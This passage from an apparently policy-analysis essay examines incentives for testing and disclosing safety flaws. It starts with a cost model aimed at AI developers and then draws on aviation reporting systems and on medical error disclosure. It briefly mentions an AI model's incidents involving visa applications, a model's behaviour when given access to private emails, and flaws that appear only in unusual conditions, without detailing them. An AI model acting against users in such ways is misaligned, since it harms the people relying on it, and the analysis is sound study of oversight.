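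The law could also require the test. The developer would then lose 0.4 on average, but it would find, fix and disclose the flaw whenever there was one. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much firms test, it should also make them disclose what they learn. Regulators rarely know enough to control testing that well. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

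A developer who is required to test still has a reason to choose a weak test. Suppose a cheaper test costs 0.2 and finds only a quarter of the flaws. With a penalty of 8, this test is worth 0.3 × 0.25 × 2 − 0.2, or −0.05, and the full test is worth −0.4, so the developer would choose the weak one. With no penalty, the weak test would be worth 0.55 and the full test 2.0, so the developer would choose the full test even without a mandate. A mandate therefore works better if lawmakers also reduce the penalty, or if they know enough about testing to specify a good test.

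### Changing the assumptions

The example gives the developer no reward for a clean result, though in practice one might attract customers or reassure a regulator. Since the full test has a 70% chance of coming back clean, a reward of about 0.6 would offset the loss of 0.4 and make testing worthwhile despite the penalty of 8. But if readers cannot judge how thorough a test was, the reward also makes the weak test more attractive, because it comes back clean 92.5% of the time. With a reward of 1, the full test is worth 0.3 and the weak one almost 0.9. Readers who judge models by the number of flaws reported will then think the careful developer has the worse model, a distortion known as surveillance bias.

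The example also assumes that a developer loses nothing by not testing, but a flaw that nobody tested for may be discovered later. Suppose the chance of that is one in four and the developer would then lose 8. By not testing, the developer would lose 0.3 × 0.25 × 8 = 0.6 on average, which is more than the 0.4 that testing costs, so it would test. This works only if outsiders have a reasonable chance of finding the flaw. They might notice a break-in at another company, but they are much less likely to notice a tendency that appears only in unusual conditions. Outsiders can miss even real incidents, as they apparently did with the visa applications by Anthropic's model until the company reported them.

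Whether liability for harm changes these incentives depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell argue that customers who can count on full compensation don't care how risky the product is, so they have no reason to leave a company that admits a flaw. Compulsory and voluntary disclosure therefore have the same effect. Under the negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care. Companies then take enough care to avoid paying, and customers bear the remaining losses, so the disclosure problem is the same as it would be without liability.

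Strict liability would also make repairs more valuable, since a fixed flaw harms nobody and the company owes nothing. If liability raised the gain from a repair in the example from 10 to 15, testing with compulsory disclosure would be worth 1.1 even with the penalty of 8. But this depends on the company compensating victims in full, which it may not do if the harm is hard to trace or exceeds what it can pay. Strict liability also does little about bad publicity over a constructed test, because there is no victim to compensate.

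Customers may also use the information to protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell mention drivers who slow down in snow if they know their car tends to skid. Similarly, a business that knew how a model behaved with access to private emails might decide not to give it that access. This makes disclosure more useful to customers and gives companies more reason to test and publish. But without strict liability, companies would still hide sufficiently bad results.

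Finally, the example assumes that the developer obeys the duty to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell think a government can at least sometimes discover what a company knows, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony, while a private auditor cannot certify that a company has no results. Suppose the government discovers a hidden flaw half the time and the developer then loses the same 8. The developer will test, repair any flaw and say nothing, which is worth 0.3 × (10 − 4) − 1 = 0.8. A large enough fine for concealment would make hiding a flaw worse for the developer than disclosing it, but if the penalty for disclosure stayed at 8, testing would again be worth −0.4 and the developer would stop testing.

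## Aviation: confidential reports and limited immunity

US aviation regulators encouraged disclosure by making it less risky to report, rather than by fining concealment. Pilots have used the resulting system for half a century.

In April 2024 a pilot approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received a cockpit alert about a helicopter about 300 feet below. The pilot never saw the helicopter, which controllers had not mentioned, and landed without trouble. The pilot reported the event to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA, and asked for better separation between arriving aircraft and the helicopters that flew along the Potomac. Nine months later an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near the same airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), includes the pilot's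 account.

### A report's path through ASRS

Anyone who works in aviation can file a report online or by post, and some airlines forward copies from their own reporting schemes. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and decide how much more work it needs. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing names.

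If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, the analysts remove identifying details and alert an organization that can correct it, but the analysts cannot order anyone to act.

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. While NASA holds the strip, an analyst can telephone the reporter to clear up anything doubtful. NASA then returns the strip, keeps no copy, and deletes anything else that might identify the people involved. The analysts merge reports of the same event into one record, classify it, and add it to a database that anyone can search. NASA then destroys the original reports. The FAA said in 2021 that there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

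Fewer than 20% of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and NASA keeps only a broad classification of the rest.

### What the FAA promises

The FAA launched the scheme on April 30, 1975, five months after the TWA 514 crash, and at first ran it itself. On the reporting form, the FAA promised to take no disciplinary action over a covered incident if the report came within five days. But pilots had little reason to trust a promise from the agency that could suspend their licences.

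By August 15 the FAA had therefore signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyse the reports, and ASRS opened in April 1976.

Reporters now have two protections. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, forbids the FAA to use a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement, except where it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn of the same act elsewhere, for example from a controller. In that case Advisory Circular 00-46 applies. The FAA may record a violation, but it waives the fine or the licence suspension on four conditions:

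- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person lacked the qualifications or competence for the job;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

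The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having filed a report. The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the sanction, so a pilot who has received one waiver may be ineligible for another for the next five years.

Some pilots have failed to meet the first condition. The FAA suspended the licence of a pilot named Booher, who had filed a report. According to the court opinion published by Justia, neither protection applied, because the FAA had not used the report and Booher did not contest a finding that the violation was deliberate. The NTSB, which also hears appeals against FAA sanctions, has narrowed the waiver further. *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a page from the law firm Shackelford, describes a case in which the NTSB upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. Pilots in this category lose the waiver, and they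 cannot be sure when they file whether their conduct will be judged this way.

The waiver removes deserved sanctions along with the disclosure penalty, but it binds only the FAA, so an employer can still dismiss the pilot.

### Schemes inside companies

ASRS cannot retrain a pilot or change an airline's procedures, because it does not keep the names. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) addresses this by working inside the company. An employee's report goes to a committee from management, the union and the FAA. If the committee accepts the report unanimously, the FAA will generally take no action against the reporter, and the committee usually works out a correction, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If the committee rejects it, the FAA may prosecute the violation.

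Accepted reports cannot be the basis for discipline, and federal rules protect them from public disclosure. The committee excludes reports that suggest gross negligence, crime, drug or alcohol use, or intentional falsification. Air traffic controllers have their own version, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP).

In ASAP, the people who could punish the reporter sit on the committee that reads the report, so employees depend more on the promise of immunity than on secrecy. Many evidently accept this, since airline staff filed 16,116 ASAP reports relating to Reagan airport alone between February 2020 and October 2024.

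Airlines can also report their own violations under a voluntary disclosure programme that the FAA set out in Advisory Circular 00-58. A company can avoid a civil penalty if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA discovers it, stops it at once and puts a lasting fix in place. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* describes the risk that the FAA will refuse the deal and shut the company down if it thinks the violation casts doubt on the company's qualifications. The FAA would also have the company's confession, whereas it normally has no access to an ASRS report. This is the American scheme closest to an AI developer's position, because the company is reporting on itself under its own name.

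### Europe's combination of duty and protection

European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, makes reporting mandatory for the most serious events. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other listed staff have 72 hours to report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, and their organization then has another 72 hours to inform the national authority. The regulation also requires channels for voluntary reports of other hazards.

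The regulation combines this duty with "just culture", which it defines as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Employers may not penalize staff on the basis of what they report. Governments must not start proceedings over an unpremeditated breach that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law still applies.

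This protection goes further than the FAA's waiver because it binds employers. The duty to report may also make reporting less conspicuous, since pilots are required to do it. But someone still has to decide afterwards whether a mistake was honest or grossly negligent. A pilot who fears being found grossly negligent may break the duty and not report, especially if there were no other witnesses.

### Investigators who cannot punish

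The NTSB, which is independent of the FAA, investigates aviation accidents in the United States. It looks for causes and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline or force the FAA to change a rule. Under international standards, the sole purpose of such an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame.

US law reinforces the separation by barring the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. A plaintiff therefore cannot show a jury the NTSB's finding of probable cause. This evidentiary privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and the parties can use the factual records that investigators compile separately, such as their measurements of wreckage.

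Like the privilege for hospital safety data, this one leaves liability in place. Victims' families sued the government over the 2025 collision, and the government responded that both the helicopter crew and the controllers had contributed to the crash, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA ignored warnings before DCA crash, federal investigators say*. But the privilege does make cooperating with investigators less risky for a company or agency.

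Limited immunity does little for an employee who fears retaliation from an employer. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate hearing that many people had been afraid to talk to her investigators, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. She had made everyone at an NTSB hearing promise not to retaliate, and said that retaliation occurred anyway.

### What the reports can show

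Pilots and others filed about 400 ASRS reports a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, for a total of 106,087 that year. By the end of 2023, ASRS had received more than two million reports. An unknown part of the 22-fold increase in monthly reports comes from online filing and transfers from airline schemes, so it is not a reliable measure of how much more candid people have become.

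The waiver also influences which events people report. A pilot who has broken a rule and thinks the FAA may find out has a strong reason to file within 10 days, even if the event holds no lesson for anyone. ASRS also receives reports from pilots who broke no rule but noticed a problem such as a badly drawn chart, though they gain nothing personally by taking the time to file.

There is less evidence about safety. By the end of 2023 the analysts had issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. From 2014 to 2023 the rate was lower, at about one for every 600, calculated from NASA's figures. This may be because the analysts are seeing more minor events, or more duplicate reports of the same event.

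Some alerts led to changes. After a 2023 alert about a holding pattern, in which aircraft circle while they wait, the FAA found that one of the pilots' charts and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern, and arranged to correct them. In response to another alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it nearer the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA chose these examples to illustrate its successes. They show that ASRS can help remove a hazard, but not how many accidents it has prevented.

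That number would be very hard to estimate. ASRS opened to the whole country at once, so there was no group of American pilots without it to compare against, and airlines were installing ground-warning equipment in the same period. The federal government has since asked pilots how effective they think ASRS is, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, but their opinions can't replace a comparison group.

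Voluntary reports are not enough to calculate an error rate. The calculation requires the number of events and the number of flights, but pilots report only an unknown share of the events. In a hypothetical example, an airport has 100 close calls in one year and pilots report 10% of them. The next year it has 60, and pilots report 25% because they trust the scheme more. Reports rise from 10 to 15 even though close calls fall by 40%.

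Report counts also change with traffic, which makes them harder to read as a measure of safety. Between 2019 and 2020 the number of ASRS reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, as the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

### What Boeing withheld

Front-line staff can report only what they are able to see. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control function called MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and pilots could hardly have reported concerns about a function they did not know existed. Several American pilots complained about the manuals through ASRS, but not until November 2018, after the first crash had revealed MCAS.

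In a January 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training the MAX required. One of the pilots learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than Boeing had told those officials, and did not tell them. The officials then left MCAS out of their report on training. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors had charged.

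Telling the FAA could have cost Boeing money. If regulators had required simulator training, the MAX would have been less attractive to airlines, and Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a promised discount of $1 million per aircraft. Limited immunity would not have prevented these losses, because they would have come from customers rather than regulators. Much of the loss would also have been deserved, since an aircraft that requires more training is worth less to an airline.

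Just culture does not help here because it protects people who make honest mistakes, not people who deceive a regulator. The FAA would have needed another way to learn what Boeing knew, such as running its own tests or requiring Boeing to hand over its results. Regulators face the same difficulty in learning about a developer's alignment findings before a model is released.

### The close calls at Reagan airport

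At Reagan airport, by contrast, there were warnings, and the FAA had many of them. The helicopter that hit American Airlines Flight 5342 on January 29, 2025, was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, which passed beneath the approach to runway 33. An airliner on a normal approach would pass about 75 feet above a helicopter flying along the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet. The gap shrank if the helicopter drifted out over the river. That night the helicopter was also too high, and its crew was relying on eyesight to avoid the airliner. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

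On May 24, 2013, an airliner had aborted its landing and narrowly missed a helicopter in the same place, according to The Air Current. The NTSB also read 13 ASRS reports from 2010 to 2024. More than one mentioned trouble on the approach to runway 33, helicopters above their prescribed height, and a single controller handling both helicopters and airliners. All three conditions were present on the night of the crash.

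The reports therefore described the hazard well but gave little idea of how common it was. The NTSB compared them with aircraft position data. The annual figures for the position data below are calculated from the NTSB's totals.

| Source | Period | Close encounters between airliners and helicopters | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports (voluntary) | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| ASAP reports by pilots (voluntary) | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
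| ATSAP reports by controllers (voluntary) | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Army near-miss reports (voluntary) | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Position data: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 | 26 |
| Position data: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |

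The two totals are both 85 by coincidence. Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not dangerous, because a nautical mile is more than 6,000 feet and the data do not show whether the pilots had each other in sight. The ASRS count is too low because most reports never enter the database.

A more consistent comparison uses the FAA's practice of counting an encounter within 500 feet as a near midair collision. FAA position data for two of the helicopter routes show 348 such encounters between January 2018 and February 2025, which the NTSB puts at 5.6 a month. The FAA's database of reported near midair collisions has only 30 from the area in 34 years, including those that did not involve helicopters.

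Compulsory reporting did not close this gap, partly because controllers had to report losses of required separation, and aircraft can come uncomfortably close without one. Local pressure may also have suppressed reports. A former quality control specialist at the airport's tower told the NTSB that losses of separation were common but largely went unreported, and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad". She said she suffered retaliation after raising safety concerns herself. This is one person's account, but Homendy said that the whole tower had raised concerns repeatedly and that FAA managers had squashed them.

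Giving individual controllers immunity from the FAA's formal sanctions does not prevent informal penalties for reporting. A manager whose tower reports more incidents may look worse than one whose staff don't report theirs.

The Army's lack of reports is harder to interpret. Its staff could report near misses anonymously, but the system offered no immunity from punishment, which may have deterred them. Some pilots may also never have realized they had been in a close call. Most of the Army pilots the NTSB interviewed wrongly believed that staying at or below the published heights kept them clear of airliners. Army and civilian helicopter operators did not routinely learn when one of their helicopters had caused an airliner's collision-avoidance system to order its crew to climb or descend. The NTSB has recommended that the Army survey its helicopter pilots about what stops them from reporting.

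### Warnings that nobody put together

Better protection for reporters would not have been enough, because the FAA failed to act on information it already had. It had no standard definition of a close encounter and did not routinely combine its position data to look for patterns. Its national monitoring grouped all the traffic at an airport together, so Reagan did not stand out despite its helicopter problem. Below 900 feet, airliners' collision-avoidance systems also suppress their instructions to climb or descend, which hid many encounters close to the runway.

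The FAA's rules called for annual reviews of helicopter routes, but it could not show the NTSB any records that it had reviewed the chart covering Route 4. In 2023 it refused a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport (AP, *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings*, 2026).

Other organizations had parts of the evidence. Flight 5342's operator, the airline pilots' union and the controllers' union told the NTSB that they had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters there. An FAA programme matched pilots' reports with controllers' reports of the same events, but neither the Army nor the area's civilian helicopter operators took part.

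Confidentiality makes outside scrutiny harder. More than 250 airlines and other organizations share safety data through a pool called ASIAS, which the FAA oversees. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may request information from the pool only if it relates to specific US airline accidents. The pool's board must approve each request, and must also give approval before the NTSB publishes anything from the pool. These terms encourage airlines to contribute, but they also prevent outsiders from spotting a pattern in the data before an accident happens.

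The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the FAA adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and create a public database of where such encounters happen. Radar can count them without requiring any pilot to admit a mistake. Confidential reports would still be needed to explain why the aircraft came so close, for example because a controller was doing two jobs.

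The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. In May 2026 it said it had stopped relying on pilots' eyesight to separate helicopters from airliners near congested airports (UA.News, *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*, 2026). But in September the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable (Ryan, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’*, 2026). One of those 11 responses concerned equipment that would show pilots the positions of nearby aircraft, which the NTSB had been recommending since before the crash. The NTSB can publish its objections but cannot overrule the FAA.

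## Medicine: protected reports, apologies and early compensation

A pilot who reports a mistake mainly risks a sanction from the FAA, which can promise to waive it. A doctor who admits a mistake risks a lawsuit from the injured patient, and no health regulator can waive that patient's right to compensation. Hospitals could copy aviation's confidential reporting, but they needed another way to deal with lawsuits.

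Error reporting in American hospitals became a national issue with *To Err Is Human* (1999), in which the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The Institute blamed badly designed systems more than careless people, and argued that staff who feared lawsuits and discipline would hide errors that others needed to learn from. It recommended requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries to state governments. Reports of lesser errors and near misses would be voluntary and confidential, and Congress would pass a law keeping them out of court.

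Doctors had practical reasons to stay silent about errors. According to *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010), some doctors and hospital risk managers thought that admitting an error might amount to giving the patient a "blank check". A malpractice payment on a doctor's behalf is also recorded in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal file that hospitals check before letting a doctor practise there. A settlement can therefore harm a doctor's career even when an insurer pays all of it.

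### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

Hospital staff can also face criminal charges. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to a computerized medicine cabinet for Versed, a sedative, to calm a patient, Charlene Murphey, before a scan. She could not find it under Murphey's name, so she used an override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial, and Murphey died.

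Vaught admitted the mistake to colleagues. The hospital dismissed her, settled privately with the family and did not report the error to state or federal regulators, who learned of it from an anonymous tip in 2018. Prosecutors charged Vaught the following year but never charged the hospital. At her trial they played a recorded interview in which she described what she had done, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She had already lost her nursing licence.

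How much of this was a penalty for disclosure is debatable. Prosecutors based their case on the warnings she ignored, and she may have deserved some sanction for that. But the hospital, which had told regulators nothing, fared better than the nurse who had been frank. The American Nurses Association warned that the prosecution would discourage other nurses from reporting. That is plausible, though one case cannot show how many have since kept quiet.

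Aviation's waiver would not have helped Vaught either, because it excludes accidents. Kentucky went further in 2024 with a law that shields health workers from criminal liability for errors in care, except for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. A prosecutor there could still argue that a nurse who overlooked as many warnings as Vaught did had been grossly negligent.

### What the 2005 Act protects

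Congress provided the protection from lawsuits in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act set up a voluntary system in which hospitals send reports to "patient safety organizations", which analyse them and advise on prevention. The inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has reviewed the system several times, most recently in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025).

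A hospital signs a contract with one of these organizations, which may be private or public but cannot be a health insurer, an accreditor or a regulator. Staff send it reports of events, often with an analysis of the causes. The organization looks for patterns across its members and sends back its findings. It can also pass reports to a national database, where a contractor removes anything that identifies the people or hospitals involved.

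The privilege covers data and analysis that the hospital prepares for the organization and then reports to it. With a few exceptions, nobody can obtain this material through a subpoena or discovery. The patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, and other original records are not privileged. If a nurse gives ten times the intended dose because two vials look alike, the patient's lawyer can obtain the chart entry recording the dose, but not the memo explaining the mix-up to the safety organization.

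The hardest cases involve documents with two purposes. Many states have their own rules requiring hospitals to write or file incident reports. *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations*, a guide by the law firm Mitchell Williams, explains that courts have refused the privilege for records that state regulations required, because the hospital had not created them solely for the safety organization. Courts have been more willing to protect reports that went to an organization and that no state law required. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court took the narrow view and ruled that a family could obtain incident reports that the hospital regarded as privileged.

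HHS OIG found that some hospitals refuse to join because they think the privilege might fail in a lawsuit. Others join but hold back reports. State inspectors working for Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65, have asked hospitals for protected documents. Some hospitals also fear that the health department will punish them for events in the national database.

More than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a safety organization when HHS OIG surveyed them for a 2019 report, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped to prevent further events. Sharing beyond the individual organization has gone badly, however. In 2022 only three organizations sent data to the national database, which received 200,110 reports that year. One organization said that it alone collected 500,000 a year. Fear is part of the reason, but members also get little useful analysis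 back. In addition, the database accepts only one standard format, which about half of the organizations working with hospitals use in some version. The agency in charge has since acted on a recommendation to clarify how it protects the data, and HHS OIG marked the recommendation as implemented in March 2026.

The privilege also has a drawback for patients. Advocates told HHS OIG that a hospital might send an embarrassing report to its safety organization just to keep it from the family. The inspectors did not establish whether this happens, but the Act gives hospitals a legal way to hide information.

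### How much harm hospitals record

The privilege is useful only for events that somebody records, and hospitals still miss about half of the harm that their patients suffer. To measure this, HHS OIG had reviewers identify harm from care in the medical records of a national sample of Medicare patients, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured the same events. HHS OIG's 2012 report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that the hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured 14% of the events among patients discharged in October 2008.

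The inspectors repeated the exercise with 770 patients discharged in October 2018, who had suffered 299 harm events, and HHS OIG published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Hospitals responded about 266 of the events. They had captured 35% of these and missed 49%, and the inspectors could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

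HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion memo, takes the fall in missed events from 86% to 49% as a sign of progress, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The first counted only incident reporting systems, whereas the second also counted other kinds of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare reports that reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Neither method needs a nurse or doctor to come forward, so hospitals could have improved their figures without any change in how safe their staff felt about reporting.

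The reasons hospitals gave also suggest that fear is not the main obstacle to reporting. In the first study, administrators said that 61% of all harm events were ones staff had not thought reportable, and that another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* says that in the second study, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications of treatment, and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying illness. Immunity would not lead staff to report events they don't recognize as reportable. However, these answers may understate the effect of blame, because a hospital is unlikely to tell a federal inspector that its staff were afraid.

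Compulsory reporting did not work well either. Federal programmes or state law required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported five. Of the events they had to report to states, they reported one in eight. Two of the events they did not report to states had contributed to patients' deaths. HHS OIG thinks confusion about the criteria was partly to blame. In one case a hospital classed an infection as present on admission, although it had developed more than three days later. Fifteen events are a small sample, and the inspectors counted an answer of "don't know" as a failure to report. Even so, a duty to report evidently achieves little if the hospital decides which events meet the definition and nobody checks.

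Reports also often led to no investigation or improvement. Of the 48 captured events that the inspectors had enough information to follow up, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Hospitals told patients about roughly a third of the harm events, according to TechTarget.

### Disclosure with an offer of compensation

Communication-and-resolution programmes try to deal with the lawsuit directly. Their designers assume that many patients sue because they want to know what happened, and that a hospital which explains, apologizes and pays what it owes will leave them less reason to. The usual sequence is:

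1. The hospital learns of an injury and promptly tells the patient or family what it knows.
2. It investigates whether the care was at fault and keeps the family informed.
3. If the care was at fault, it admits this and apologizes. If not, it explains why it reached that conclusion.
4. Where it was at fault, it offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Otherwise it defends any claim.

A Veterans Affairs hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, was an early example. Nine years into its programme, it had moved from the highest quarter to the lowest quarter of comparable hospitals for malpractice payments. Other hospitals were slow to follow, perhaps because Lexington treated mostly veterans and federal law set special rules for suing it.

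The best-known programme began at the University of Michigan Health System in July 2001. Until then, the hospital had usually passed each claim to a defence lawyer. Under the programme, risk managers with clinical backgrounds led the investigations and talked to the patients. By February 2003 the hospital had connected the programme with its wider safety work, so that an investigation could lead to safety fixes as well as compensation. Kachalia and colleagues compared claims from before the programme began with claims from after February 2003.

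| Monthly average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Other claims per 100,000 encounters | 4.90 | 3.77 |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

The rate of new claims per patient encounter (one hospital discharge or one outpatient visit) fell by 36%, though with so few claims a month the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 56%. The fall was statistically significant for lawsuits but not for other claims. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95.

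The hospital counted both patients' demands and its own offers as claims, so a programme that sought out patients to compensate could easily have raised the number of claims. But the study left out payments below $5,000 to patients without a lawyer.

There was no comparison hospital, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan in the same years. The state had also capped some damages and required patients to give six months' notice of a lawsuit, although it did so in 1994, long before the programme. In the programme's favour, the hospital's claims rate was flat from 1995 until 2001 and then started to fall. Its actuaries had expected the rate to stay flat, but it ended up more than 25% below their forecast. That forecast relied partly on the hospital's own history, so it is a weak substitute for a control group. The safety work may also have prevented injuries, in which case some of the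 fall was not due to candour.

The hospital also paid fewer claims, about 53 a year before the programme and 32 afterwards, and the share of closed claims that it paid fell from 50.5% to 42.8%. This may be because patients were satisfied with an explanation, or because lawyers believed the hospital when it denied an error. Kachalia and colleagues, several of whom worked for the health system, accept that the drop may also raise doubts about whether the hospital disclosed every error.

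Staff incident reports to the risk managers rose from 2,660 in the fiscal year 2001 to 15,650 in 2008, even though a report could now lead to a disclosure to the patient. However, the rise began before the programme, with reports increasing from 360 in 1998 to 2,622 in 2000. Unlike many hospitals, Michigan employed nearly all its doctors, insured them through its own company and generally settled in its own name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the federal data bank. Hospitals whose doctors have separate insurers would find it harder to protect them in this way.

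Two studies from Massachusetts tested the idea elsewhere. *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, by Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, followed a programme at two academic medical centres and two community hospitals from 2013 to 2015. The programme handled 989 events, according to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead*. Only 9% met the criteria for compensation, the median payment was $75,000, and 5% of the events led to claims or lawsuits. Stanford compared that payment with a national median of about $225,000 for plaintiffs who won malpractice lawsuits in 2015. Those plaintiffs probably had worse injuries on average, so the difference does not measure what the programme saved.

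*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018), the second study, had a control group, which the Michigan study lacked. It compared trends at the four hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had no programme. The data ran from 2006, about six years before the programme began, to 2017. New claims became less frequent at both community hospitals and one of the academic centres, while the rate at the comparison hospitals stayed flat, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims*. Legal defence costs also improved at some hospitals. Most other measures did not change significantly, and none of the four hospitals did worse.

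The economists LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023) later argued in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* that the analysis contained three serious statistical flaws. Four of the original researchers replied that they had not intended a causal analysis. LeCraw and her co-authors welcomed that statement in *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023). The Massachusetts results are therefore better evidence that hospitals can be open without a surge in malpractice claims than that openness reduces claims.

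### Why a model predicted more claims

In *Disclosure of medical injury to patients* (2007), Studdert and colleagues had predicted such a surge. They simulated what would happen if hospitals told patients about their injuries, and concluded that the number and cost of claims would very probably rise, because most people injured by medical care never make a claim and many may not know that an error caused their injury.

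Disclosure can increase the total number of claims even if it dissuades many patients from claiming. Suppose a hypothetical hospital's errors injure 1,000 patients, of whom 30 would normally claim. If disclosure dissuades half of those 30, it removes 15 claims. But if it also prompts 5% of the other 970 to claim, it adds about 48, and the total more than doubles to about 63. The total would fall only if disclosure prompted fewer than about 1.5% of the 970 to claim.

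Michigan's experience doesn't refute this prediction, which assumed that hospitals would tell injured patients in general. A hospital can only disclose the injuries it notices. If Michigan's systems missed as many events as the hospitals in the federal samples did, most of the injured patients who would not have made claims before still didn't make them. Michigan also offered compensation when it disclosed injuries, and Kachalia and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to hospitals that disclose without making an offer. A patient with a fair offer has less need of a lawyer than one with only an admission. The hospital was also trying to reduce injuries at the same time, which would lower claims whatever patients were told.

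The two findings are therefore compatible. A hospital may see fewer lawsuits if it discloses and pays for the errors it finds, but it might see many more claims if it found and disclosed every error. Most of the extra cost would be compensation it already owed those patients, not a penalty for disclosure, though the expense would still give the hospital a reason not to look too hard for errors.

### Laws that protect only the apology

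Most American states have apology laws, which stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. Many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened to you". Fewer protect admissions of fault, so if a doctor says "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong drug", the patient may still be able to use the admission about the drug as evidence.

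States adopted apology laws at different times, so researchers can compare changes in states that had just passed one with changes in states that had not. Ho and Liu (2011) used this method in *Does Sorry Work?* to study malpractice payments and found that the laws could speed up settlements. Payments and settlement times fell most for severe injuries. Their data came from the National Practitioner Data Bank, which records payments, so they could not study claims that ended without one.

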